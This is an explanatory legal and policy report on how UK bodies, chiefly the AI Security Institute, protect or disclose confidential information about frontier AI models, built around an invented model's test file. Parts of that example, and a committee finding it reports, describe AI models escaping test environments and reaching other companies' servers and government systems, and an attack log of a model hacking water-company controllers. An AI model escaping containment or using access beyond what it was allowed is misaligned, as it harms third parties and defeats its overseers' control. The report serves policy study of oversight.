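# Confidentiality and disclosure of frontier AI model information held by UK public bodies

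## What the UK government learns about frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies based mostly in the United States and China build these models, and some of them let a unit of the British government, the AI Security Institute (AISI), test a new model before they release it. AISI's staff try to find out how much the model would help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, how hard it is to get round the developer's safeguards, and whether the model might escape its operators' control. They also learn commercial information, including the fact that the model exists.

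Developers share this information expecting officials to keep it confidential. Nobody should publish some of it, because an accurate, detailed account of how to cause harm is itself dangerous (an information hazard). MPs, other regulators and the people who will use the model have good reason to want much of the rest. No Act of Parliament deals specifically with this information. Officials work under their agreements with developers, the judge-made law of confidence, the criminal offences for leaking official secrets, and the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

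### The AI Security Institute

The government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. As of June 2026, AISI said it had £66m a year in funding and more than a hundred technical staff. It also said its work with AI companies had brought "privileged access to their development approaches". So pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its developer releases it, is only one of the ways officials learn a company's secrets.

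*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave AISI a narrow role. AISI would not be a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not label any system safe. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. Ministers wanted it to act as a "trusted intermediary" because developers had no clear channel for telling the government things, while competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. The paper also argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, since these need very sensitive knowledge. Some of the secrets in AISI's files therefore belong to the state, which supplied them when it designed the tests.

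AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it relies on the goodwill of the laboratories in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, found that it has no statutory power in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee added that other regulators also have no power to test AI systems before release. Access also depends on foreign governments. The United States delayed it for some advanced models in the summer of 2026, as the chair of the Business and Trade Committee reminded ministers in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

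It is unclear which department AISI now belongs to. This matters because AISI has no legal existence apart from its department, so the department makes AISI's agreements and answers requests for its papers. Until 2026 AISI was a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A reorganisation that year created the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but the footer of AISI's website still named the old department when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November. The Minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, signed a letter to MPs from the Cabinet Office in September (Narayan, 2026), and the government issued his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), in the names of both the Cabinet Office and the new department.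 AISI probably moved to the new department with the science brief and nobody has updated the footer, but this is an inference.

### An example file

AISI learns things that are sensitive for quite different reasons, so the label "sensitive information" is too broad to test any rule with. In an invented example, a developer in California has finished a model, M, and plans to release it in eight weeks. AISI has tested M and holds a file of six items.

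1. The model's existence and its release date. Secrecy serves the developer, which does not want rivals to time their own launches against M. It does almost nothing for public safety. Rivals, investors and journalists would like to know the date. So would the people who defend hospitals and banks against hackers, and they have the better claim, since eight weeks' warning of a stronger hacking tool is worth having.

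2. The safeguard settings: which requests M's filters block, how suspicious a request has to look before they block it, and which customers the developer exempts. The developer will call the settings a trade secret, meaning information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has had reasonable protection from its owner. Public safety points the same way, because an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just beneath it. Independent researchers and business customers have a legitimate interest too, though most of them want to know how often the filters fail, and AISI could tell them that without revealing a single setting.

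3. The developer's own test results. In the company's tests, M completed 22 of 50 hacking exercises. Secrecy protects the company's reputation and its position with customers. A bare total gives an attacker very little. Customers, insurers, competitors and MPs would all want the figure, and they would want to know how the company arrived at it.

4. AISI's scores. AISI's testers, using their own exercises and with the filters switched off, got M through 37 of 50. The developer would much rather nobody saw that figure a few weeks before launch. The state has a separate worry. If the exercises leak, they may end up in the training data of the next model, whose score will then mean nothing, and some of them may draw on classified knowledge. Those are good reasons to hide the exercises and rather weak ones to hide the total. Parliament, allied governments and every buyer of M would want it, and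 taxpayers paid for it. AISI also produced this item itself, where the developer supplied the test results in item 3, and some of the legal rules turn on that difference.

5. A detailed account of a dangerous capability. This is the testers' log, which records command by command how M broke into a type of controller that water companies use. Secrecy serves the public's safety first and the state's security with it. The developer's wishes hardly matter, because the log would be just as dangerous if the company agreed to publish it. But some people need it quickly: the manufacturer of the controller, the water companies, the National Cyber Security Centre, and other developers whose models may be able to do the same.

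6. A report of an incident. During the developer's own testing M got out of its test environment and spent forty minutes on a server belonging to another company. The developer gains most from silence, since the report could bring lawsuits and bad headlines. For as long as the hole that M used stays open, public safety is a reason for silence as well, and it stops being one when somebody closes the hole. The owner of the server would want to know at once. The police, the data protection regulator and rival laboratories have claims of their own, and so eventually does the public.

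Some of these items stay sensitive for longer than others. M's release date needs no protection after the launch, but the attack log stays dangerous until every water company has replaced its controllers, which could take years. Disclosing one item can also reveal another. An official who publishes AISI's score in the third week also reveals that M exists. If the official adds that the worst results concerned water controllers, attackers get a hint about where to look, even if none of the log is published.

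### Bodies, bars, gateways and exemptions

Four terms come up whenever lawyers discuss who may see a file like M's.

A statutory body is a public body whose existence, functions and powers are set by an Act of Parliament. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a statutory body, but AISI is not, because ministers created and renamed it without an Act. The difference matters in practice because a statutory body may do only what its Act allows, including with information.

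Many such Acts contain a statutory bar, a provision that forbids the body to disclose certain information, and breaching it is often a criminal offence. If a regulator held M's file under a bar of this type, an employee who passed the developer's test results to a newspaper could be prosecuted. An information gateway is an exception to the bar that permits or requires disclosure to a named recipient or for a named purpose. A suitable gateway could allow the regulator to send the incident report to the police and the attack log to the National Cyber Security Centre, while disclosure to the newspaper would remain prohibited.

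Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a public authority for information, and the authority must supply it unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions are absolute. Others are qualified, which means that the authority must also show that the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. An exemption entitles officials to refuse a request. Unlike a bar, which forbids them to publish, it leaves them free to publish the information if no other rule stops them.

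No Act set up AISI, so no legislation written for it bars disclosure or provides a gateway that permits disclosure. Its staff keep M's file secret because of agreements and the general law. When they want to warn the water companies, they have to work out whether those agreements and that law allow it.

### Legislation up to December 2026

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, did not answer yes or no, but wrote that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing regulators (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). On that view, the state supervises the hospital or bank that uses M and needs no special powers over the laboratory that made it. A regulator at the point of use would see little of M's file, and none of it before release.

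Two parliamentary committees rejected that position in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law. It objected that existing law lets developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find the risks. MPs and peers outside the government have also proposed AI laws through private members' bills, which rarely become law. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions the latest, an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

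The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes the fuller case in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 as House of Commons paper HC 689. The committee wrote it after a year in which, by its account, AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. It praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but said that, while developers cooperate only by choice, the state can't be sure of seeing a new model before launch or of hearing about incidents. Nor can it be sure that anyone will act when its own assessment of a model's safety contradicts the company's. In M's file, the developer's figure is 22 and AISI's is 37, and nobody in Britain could make the developer delay the launch because of that difference.

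The committee counted ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Five concern what the state is able to find out:

- no statutory powers of access to models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The other five concern how the state can act on what it knows. Britain has no definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds, too few controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models, and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. It also has weak safeguards for irreversible releases and inadequate rules on liability and redress.

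According to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the committee recommended that ministers introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could order independent checks on what developers claim about safety. It could also call a temporary halt to training or tests that carry high risks, hold back or ban a model's release, and suspend a service that is already running. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. SCL also reported evidence that explains why the committee wanted outside checks. Developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own systems meet them.

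The committee's plan would change the problem of M's file in two ways. First, a public body would hold more of the file, because the law would require the developer to hand it over and the developer could no longer protect an item by withholding it. Second, two bodies would hold the file. AISI would have the scores and the attack log, and the regulator would need both before it could halt a release, so somebody would have to write a rule allowing AISI to share them. There is still a respectable argument for keeping the two bodies separate. A company may speak more freely to scientists who cannot stop its launch, and would presumably speak less freely if everything it told them went straight to the regulator. The committee also held that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, and no regulator could meet that obligation while keeping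 the file closed.

The government has moved towards legislation but has not promised any. In his letter of 23 September, Narayan kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He went a little further in his speech on 12 October, saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July. The next day he read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, printed the exchange; Liam Byrne was one of the questioners and chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that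 current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. None of the quoted passages names a company or a model. They show that AISI's knowledge can reach the public as an overall judgment, without the individual files.

Burnham told the MPs that he hopes to reach an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, based on four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. He spoke of developers "having to be transparent about what they know" and reporting incidents rapidly, and suggested that independent experts could work inside the laboratories to verify their claims. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published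 about Anthropic's use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would really accept such principles. Burnham answered by describing his conversations with the laboratories' leaders, including Anthropic's.

*We need to draw a line in the sand*, issued by 10 Downing Street on 30 November, announced a new Cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham and cited another £500 million in the Budget for work that includes testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. It announced no AI bill, and the one bill it promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, concerns the security of essential services. Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

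## Agreements, the law of confidence and secrecy offences

A developer that lets AISI test M gets most of its protection from agreements and the law of confidence, because Parliament wrote the criminal offences mainly to deter spies and leakers.

### The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then contained AISI, published memoranda of understanding with three developers. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from February, is mostly about using AI in public services. On testing, it states only an intention to continue Anthropic's research collaboration with AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, has a section on technical information exchange, but it says only that the work "may include"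 a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

Google DeepMind made the firmest offer. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", and the two sides will exchange information about AI capabilities, including signs that progress is speeding up. The memorandum is between the Secretary of State, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC. It dates from December 2025 and runs for 36 months.

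All three memoranda are voluntary and none is legally binding. None contains a clause on commercial confidentiality or on who may publish test results. The data clause in the Google DeepMind memorandum covers only privacy law and personal data, and the settings of M's filters are not personal data. The nearest thing to a commitment on publication is a post on the company's blog, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), which promised joint reports and publications and said Google DeepMind would share proprietary models, data and ideas. That promise does not cover findings that the two sides disagree about publishing.

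Each memorandum is also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning that it does not affect any that exist. So the rules for a file like M's are probably in separate testing agreements, which neither the government nor the developers have published. It is therefore unclear whether AISI could publish its score of 37 if the developer objected, whether the developer sees a draft first and can strike things out, and whether the duty of secrecy ends when M goes on sale, after some number of years, or never. It is also unclear whether the agreements allow AISI to warn the water companies, and whether an English or a Californian court would hear a dispute.

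### Breach of confidence

If a testing agreement is a binding contract, a court will start with its terms. If the agreement isn't binding, or doesn't cover the point in dispute, the developer can still sue for breach of confidence. The leading case is *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), decided in the Chancery Division of the High Court. An inventor had spent three months giving a manufacturer drawings and ideas for his moped engine, but they never signed a contract. The manufacturer broke off the talks and launched its own moped, with a piston of the inventor's design. Mr Justice Megarry held that a claimant without a contract normally has to prove three things.

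The information must be confidential in nature, which rules out anything the public already knows. M's release date therefore qualifies only until the launch. The information need not be complicated. Megarry thought that a simple idea is more likely to need protection, so the developer's bare result of 22 out of 50 can qualify. He doubted that courts would protect "trivial tittle-tattle", but most of M's file is not trivial, since a rival would pay for it.

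The owner must also have handed the information over in circumstances that create a duty of confidence. Megarry asked whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence. Where businesses share something valuable for a common purpose, he said, a recipient who denies the duty carries "a heavy burden". AISI would struggle to deny it, because a company gives it an unreleased model for agreed tests and every official involved knows why the model is secret. The developer therefore has some protection even without a signed agreement.

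AISI's scores and attack log are a harder case, because AISI made them rather than receiving them from the developer. The developer would argue that AISI could produce them only because it had M early, with the filters off, so the results are as confidential as the model. AISI could reply that it wrote the exercises and did the work, and Megarry accepted that skill and ingenuity can create new confidential information out of public material. On that argument, the scores are the government's confidential information, and it can choose whether to publish them. The developer probably has the better case before launch and a weaker one afterwards, though few outsiders will ever be able to test M with its filters off.

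Finally, the recipient must have used the information without authority and to the owner's detriment. Testing M is clearly authorised, but publishing the results may not be, and this is where the unpublished agreements matter most. Megarry left open whether a claimant must always show detriment, since someone might want to keep a secret to protect a friend or relation. A developer that lost customers after a bad score could easily show detriment.

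Winning the case may not help the developer much. Megarry thought that in commercial cases the duty was closer to not using the information without paying than to not using it at all, and he let the manufacturer go on making mopeds on condition that it set aside a royalty for each engine. Money is a poor remedy once M's filter settings are on the internet, so the developer would want an injunction before publication. In an ordinary civil claim, however, section 21 of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 prevents a court from granting an injunction against the Crown and allows it only to declare the developer's rights. Injunctions against ministers are available in judicial review, the procedure for challenging the lawfulness of official decisions, so a well-advised developer would probably use that instead.

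A person who reveals a secret has a defence if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in keeping the confidence. In *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*, a 1980s case reported by ICLR, employees of a company that made electronic breathalysers took internal memoranda about how the devices worked and offered them to a newspaper. The company got an injunction, but the Court of Appeal lifted it because an unreliable breathalyser could lead to innocent drivers being convicted. M's file raises a similar issue because the developer's figure is 22 and AISI's is 37, and customers may be relying on the lower one.

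The defence is still a bad basis for routine publication. A legal commentary on health regulation, Mondaq's *The Select Committee on Health's Report on NICE Confidentiality Concerns*, makes the point that public interest is a case-by-case question and gives an authority no general licence to release what companies send it. The recipient matters as well. A court would probably excuse an official who sent the attack log to the manufacturer of the water controllers, or told the owner of the server about the break-in, and would be much less forgiving if he posted either document online. He would have to decide first and find out later whether a judge agreed with him. (The defence also matters for Freedom of Information requests, since the exemption for confidential information depends on whether the developer could sue successfully.)

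### How officials may use what they hold

Public bodies have a further duty to use information for the purpose for which they got it. In *Marcel v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1992), police had seized documents during a fraud investigation, and the victim of the fraud obtained a subpoena ordering them to produce the documents for his own civil case. The Court of Appeal held that the police had to comply unless the documents' owner would himself have had grounds to refuse. It also held that police may keep and use seized papers only for the purposes of their statutory powers, such as investigating crime and returning stolen property, and for acts reasonably incidental to those purposes, which in some cases include showing the papers to third parties.

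In a later case against the Serious Fraud Office, the High Court similarly ruled that the duty of confidence over documents obtained by compulsion gives way to a court order unless a statute clearly provides otherwise, as the *New Law Journal* reported.

AISI cannot compel anyone to hand over information, so *Marcel* matters mainly for the regulator that MPs have asked for. If that regulator demanded M's file for safety purposes, it could not pass the settings to officials who were helping a British competitor. But the company whose server M broke into could ask a court to order the regulator to produce the incident report, and the regulator could not refuse just because it had promised secrecy.

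In *In Re Smith Kline & French Laboratories Ltd* (1989) the House of Lords dealt with the opposite complaint, that a regulator was making too much use of the information it held. The company had obtained a licence for its ulcer drug, Tagamet, in 1976 by giving the medicines licensing authority its test data and manufacturing details. In 1987 two makers of cheaper copies applied for licences, and the authority planned to compare their applications with the Tagamet file. The company sued, proposing that the authority seal the file and keep anyone who had worked on it away from the new applications.

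Lord Templeman, with whom the other judges agreed, thought this would be impracticable and "highly dangerous". The authority had to protect patients and treat applicants alike, and it could do neither if its experts had to ignore part of what they knew. It could therefore use the file for any of its functions under the Medicines Act 1968, even if this harmed the company, because companies had to accept such use to take part in a system that Parliament had designed to protect the public. Giving the information to third parties for other purposes would be "unconscionable".

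A statutory AI regulator would benefit greatly from this ruling. If it learned from M's incident report how a model gets out of a test environment, it could check the next developer's model for the same behaviour without asking M's developer for permission.

AISI is in a weaker position than the licensing authority, whose functions were listed in an Act. AISI has policy papers and its agreements, and a developer could argue that it handed M over for a single set of tests. Lord Templeman also discussed an Australian case in which a trade commission had promised to keep an oil company's report confidential, and a judge stopped it from using the report to prosecute the company. Lord Templeman found the decision surprising but distinguished it because the British authority had made no such promise. AISI has very likely made one in its agreements.

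The Supreme Court has since made clear that the duty does not depend on compulsion. *R (on the application of Ingenious Media Holdings plc and another)* (2016) concerned a senior tax official's off-the-record remarks to journalists about an investment company's tax schemes. In a judgment quoted by the media law blog Inforrm (2016), Lord Toulson said that the duty generally arises when a body receives confidential information under a legal power or "in furtherance of a public duty". AISI's voluntary testing fits the second description well enough.

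The lower courts had deferred to the tax authority's view that talking to the journalists was justified. According to the law firm JHA's *Supreme Court rejects Court of Appeal approach to HMRC duty of confidentiality*, the Supreme Court called it a "cardinal error" to assume that judicial review principles, under which courts often leave the decision to officials, were the only ones that applied. So if AISI published M's score and the developer sued, the judge would decide whether AISI had broken a confidence, and AISI could not win just by showing that its decision was reasonable.

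This rule is more restrictive than it looks because the department that tests models also deals with AI companies for other purposes. The memoranda cover public services, infrastructure and research as well as security, and other officials in the department may be buying AI systems or seeking investment. If a procurement team used AISI's score to negotiate a lower price from M, the department would be using the information for another purpose, even though no outsider would have learned anything.

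Developers can also invoke human rights law, which protects companies' property as well as people's. In *Veolia ES Nottinghamshire Ltd v Nottinghamshire County Council & Ors* (2010), a resident asked to see a council's waste contract. The Audit Commission Act 1998 let interested persons inspect documents relating to a council's accounts, with an exception for personal information but none for commercial secrets.

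Lord Justice Rix, in the Court of Appeal, saw no reason why valuable commercial information could not count as a "possession" under Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. He thought the court could read the Act as exempting such information unless disclosure was justified. He would have preferred a simple rule, but wrote that the Convention requires a balance on the facts of each case. He weighed the public's interest in how councils spend money against the harm to the public if firms became less willing to deal with public bodies because doing so exposed their secrets.

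Veolia admitted in that case that it could tolerate the release of its invoices and payment formulas, but said that disclosing its financial model and profit margin would do far more harm. Rix could see no justification for disclosing those. M's developer would make the same argument for its filter settings, but would find it much harder to make for the bare test results. The balance between confidentiality and disclosure will also matter if Parliament ever passes an AI Act with a duty to publish. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, courts would read such a duty narrowly where its wording allowed, to protect the developer's property, but they could not strike it down.

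### Trade secrets and secrecy offences

The three-part definition of a trade secret comes from the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018. Information counts as secret if the people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it (Dagg, Baldwin and colleagues, *Trade Secrets 2025*, 2025). The Regulations add less protection than a developer might hope, because disclosing a trade secret is unlawful under them when it amounts to a breach of confidence, so the *Coco* test still applies. They do help with procedure, for instance by letting a court protect the secret during litigation.

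The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for Crown servants, including civil servants, and government contractors to disclose certain kinds of official information without lawful authority. The Act covers security and intelligence, defence, international relations, and information whose disclosure would be likely to lead to crime or hinder the police. It does not list commercial secrets as a protected category. For the first three categories, the prosecution normally has to show that the disclosure was damaging. The maximum sentence is two years, and the House of Lords held in 2002 that there is no public interest defence. Officials commit no offence under the Act when they disclose information in accordance with their official duty, so the Act does not stop ministers from publishing a developer's information.

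Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 protects commercial secrets only against foreign states. A person commits an offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, if they obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power, or intending to benefit one, when they know or ought to know that they have no authority to do so. The definition of a trade secret is looser than the one in the 2018 Regulations because it covers information that could reasonably be expected to be protected, even if the owner did not protect it. A developer that failed to protect a secret might therefore lose its civil claim, while the person who took the secret could still be convicted.

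No court has applied these laws to a file like M's. The table gives one interpretation of how far each law would reach. For section 2, it assumes that somebody passes the item to a foreign government.

| Item in M's file | Trade Secrets Regulations 2018 | Official Secrets Act 1989 | National Security Act 2023, section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence and release date | Probably, until launch | No | Probably, until launch |
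| 2. Safeguard settings | Yes | Arguable, if criminals could use them to get past the filters | Yes |
| 3. Developer's test results | Arguable | No | Probably |
| 4. AISI's scores | Doubtful, since AISI produced them | Not the total; perhaps the exercises, if they draw on intelligence work | Arguable |
| 5. Attack log | Doubtful, since its danger matters more than its commercial value | Yes, as likely to lead to crime | Doubtful, though other offences in the Act could apply |
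| 6. Incident report | Doubtful | Perhaps, while the hole is open or the police are investigating | Doubtful |

If an AISI official gave the developer's test results to a journalist, or sold them to a rival company with no link to a foreign government, neither Act would make that disclosure a crime. He would lose his job and the developer could sue him. If he took money, he would probably have committed some other offence, such as bribery or fraud.

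### Officials who join developers

Suppose one of M's testers resigns in the fourth week and joins a rival laboratory. He takes no documents, but he remembers roughly what triggers the filters. This would be harder to investigate than a leak.

The tester's duty of confidence continues after he leaves, and the Civil Service Code forbids both serving and former officials to disclose official information without authority. But in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that former employees may use their general skill and knowledge, though they must keep their old employer's trade secrets. The threshold on M's filter is clearly a secret. A feeling for which kinds of attack tend to work on filters is probably skill, and the tester may not be able to say which he is using. Megarry worried about this problem in *Coco*. The law forbids a recipient to use a secret as a "spring-board"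 even after it becomes public, and Megarry admitted that he could not see how an honest person who already knew the answer was supposed to comply.

Under the government's Business Appointment Rules, ministers and senior officials must seek advice before taking outside jobs in the two years after they leave. More junior civil servants must apply in some circumstances, including when they have seen commercially sensitive information about their new employer's competitors. That condition would cover almost any AISI tester who joins an AI laboratory.

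The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) applied the rules in September 2025, when it considered a request from Rishi Sunak, the former Prime Minister who had launched AISI, to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) allowed the appointment on conditions. For two years from leaving office, Sunak was not to lobby the government for Anthropic or advise the company on government bids and contracts. He was also not to draw, with no time limit, on "privileged information" from his time as a minister, meaning official information that is not public.

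The committee was somewhat reassured that he had left office 14 months earlier, though it accepted that nobody could easily show that everything he had known was out of date. After 14 months, M's release date would no longer be sensitive, and the filter settings probably would not be either, but the attack log still would be. The rules are not statutory, and ACOBA could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government abolished ACOBA in October 2025 and split its work between the Civil Service Commission and the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards.

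The question became political in September 2026. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a statutory body that funds ambitious research. He took a job at Anthropic leading its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, and planned to keep the ARIA chair. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, an ARIA spokesperson said that the department had formally reviewed the arrangement and that Clifford would step back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise.

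In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September, Science, Innovation and Technology Committee chair Chi Onwurah said there was "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what would prevent the sharing, "intentional or otherwise", of commercially valuable information that came to Clifford through ARIA. Recusal does not remove the risk of unintentional sharing, because a person kept out of one meeting still knows what he learned at earlier ones.

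Clifford resigned on 7 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*). For those two months he was to be both a senior Anthropic employee and the chair of a public research funder. Neither Onwurah nor Liam Byrne, whose committee also wrote to the government, accused him of passing on information. ARIA does not test unreleased models for the government, so what he knew was presumably less sensitive than M's file.

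In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked the department for details of the arrangement and whether it would publish its assessments and the safeguards it had agreed. The department had a precedent for publishing them. In May, Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) had publicly described how the government's AI investment unit recruited its managing partner and what interests she declared. A department could do the same for a tester who leaves AISI for a laboratory. It could name the companies whose files he had seen and the work he must not take part in without revealing anything in the files, as long as it waited until models like M had launched.

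## Statutory bars on disclosure

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, is subject to a statutory bar on disclosure, Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002, but AISI is not subject to one. A CMA employee could therefore go to prison for leaking a supermarket's sales forecasts that the CMA received in a merger inquiry, while an AISI official who leaked test results to a journalist could not.

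### How Part 9 works

Part 9 of the Enterprise Act covers "specified information". Section 238 defines this as information that came to a public authority in connection with its functions under certain Parts of the Act, which deal with mergers, cartels and similar matters, or under another law listed in Schedule 14. The definition includes information that a company volunteered as well as information that the authority demanded. Part 9 applies to local councils' trading standards officers as well as to the CMA, because the officers enforce several of the listed laws.

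Section 237 prohibits anyone from disclosing specified information about an individual's affairs during that person's lifetime, or about the business of an undertaking (roughly, anyone who carries on an economic activity) while it exists. The prosecution does not have to show that disclosure would do harm. Unlike the law of confidence, section 237 protects a company's routine letters as well as its secrets.

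The bar does not apply to information that has already been made public "by any lawful means", as the explanatory notes to the Enterprise Act put it. The CMA can therefore discuss a new product once the company has announced it. If an employee leaks the plan in breach of confidence, however, the bar still applies, so on a literal reading CMA staff could commit an offence by confirming details that are already online.

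Section 239 allows an authority to disclose information with consent, which it may need from more than one party. Whoever supplied the information must consent, if they held it lawfully and the authority knows who they are. Any individual whose affairs it concerns must also consent, as must whoever currently runs the business it concerns. A director, secretary or other officer can consent on a company's behalf. If a bank sent the CMA a memo about one of its software suppliers, the CMA would need consent from both companies to publish it.

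Part 9 also contains gateways, which need nobody's consent. Whatever the ground for disclosure, section 244 of the Enterprise Act requires the authority to consider three things first:

- the need to leave out, as far as practicable, any "sensitive information", meaning information that it would be against the public interest to disclose
- the need to leave out, as far as practicable, commercial information that might significantly harm a business's legitimate interests, and private information that might significantly harm an individual
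- how far the disclosure of that commercial or private information is necessary for the purpose of the disclosure

These definitions, in section 246A of the Enterprise Act, depend on what the authority "thinks" the effect would be. A company can stamp every page "commercial in confidence", but the authority decides whether disclosure would do serious harm. It must only "have regard" to the three considerations, so it can include a damaging figure if it has a good enough reason. (The definitions took full effect in January 2025 and left a small drafting slip behind, since the third consideration still refers to paragraphs (a) and (b) of a subsection that no longer has any.)

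Anyone who discloses information in breach of the bar commits an offence under section 245 of the Enterprise Act. The maximum sentence is two years in prison in the Crown Court or three months in a magistrates' court, and either court can impose a fine instead or as well. The same penalties apply to anyone who receives information under Part 9 and uses it for a purpose that Part 9 does not permit. Section 245 gives officials no defence of honest mistake, though a court might read a requirement of knowledge into it.

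The Energy Act 2013, which established the Office for Nuclear Regulation, takes a different approach. Its schedule on offences relating to disclosure and use of protected information gives a defence to people who had no reason to suspect that the information was protected, or who took all reasonable precautions. AISI's researchers would want a similar defence because they work with published papers, their own ideas and developers' secrets together, and may honestly forget where a fact came from.

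### Why Part 9 does not cover AISI

AISI belongs to a government department, which is a public authority, so it meets that part of the definition. But neither the Enterprise Act nor any law in Schedule 14 gives it the job of testing AI models, so Part 9 does not protect M's file, however sensitive its contents.

Schedule 14 to the Enterprise Act lists a miscellaneous set of laws. In July 2024 it included the Hallmarking Act 1973, the Video Recordings Act 1984, the Fireworks Act 2003 and the Subsidy Control Act 2022. The entry closest to AI was Part 1 of the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, which sets security rules for consumer products that connect to the internet. Parliament has added more entries since, but none of them are about testing frontier models.

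Because the bar depends on the function, it can protect one copy of a document and not another. If the CMA investigated a merger between M's developer and a chip company, and the developer sent it the results showing that M completed 22 of 50 exercises, Part 9 would forbid the CMA's staff to disclose that score. If AISI's staff held the same document, only the agreement and the law of confidence would restrain them. Other teams in AISI's department may well hold information that Part 9 covers, since ministers have functions under several of the listed laws.

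### How Parliament could bring a new body in

Ministers can add laws to Schedule 14 by order, without a new Act, unless either House of Parliament votes to annul the order. They added the Hallmarking Act this way in 2003. The process can be quick. The Enterprise Act 2002 (Part 9 Restrictions on Disclosure of Information) (Specification) Order 2018, which used a related power to let authorities share information with Ofgem, the energy regulator, came into force less than ten weeks after the minister made it. But an order would not help AISI now, because no law gives AISI a function for ministers to add. Parliament would first have to give statutory functions to AISI, or to the regulator that MPs have proposed.

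The Act that did this could add itself to Schedule 14 in one line, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is the obvious precedent. Part 1 of the 2024 Act gives the CMA powers over the largest digital companies, and section 109 added Part 1 to Schedule 14 from 1 January 2025. If the CMA used those powers to ask Google how its AI models select search results, Part 9 would cover the answers. The scheme therefore already protects some information about frontier models, but only information that companies give to a competition regulator.

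The 2024 Act extended Part 9 to other subjects too. One chapter lets the CMA demand information from companies that distribute or sell petrol and diesel, so that it can assess competition between them. According to the official notes on Part 5, section 317 applies the bar to anything the CMA obtains through its functions under that chapter, with the usual criminal penalty. Better Regulation's *Consequential amendments* (2024), a commercial copy of section 289, has a further entry for the chapter on consumer savings schemes. The 2024 Act also replaced the old gateway for sending information abroad.

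An AI Act could follow this pattern, and a criminal penalty would then protect M's developer against leaks without the need for a new offence. Joining Part 9 would not stop the new body from publishing information under a separate power or duty, such as a requirement in the AI Act to publish a safety report on each model. Section 237(6) preserves such powers and duties, although the body would still have to consider the three matters in section 244.

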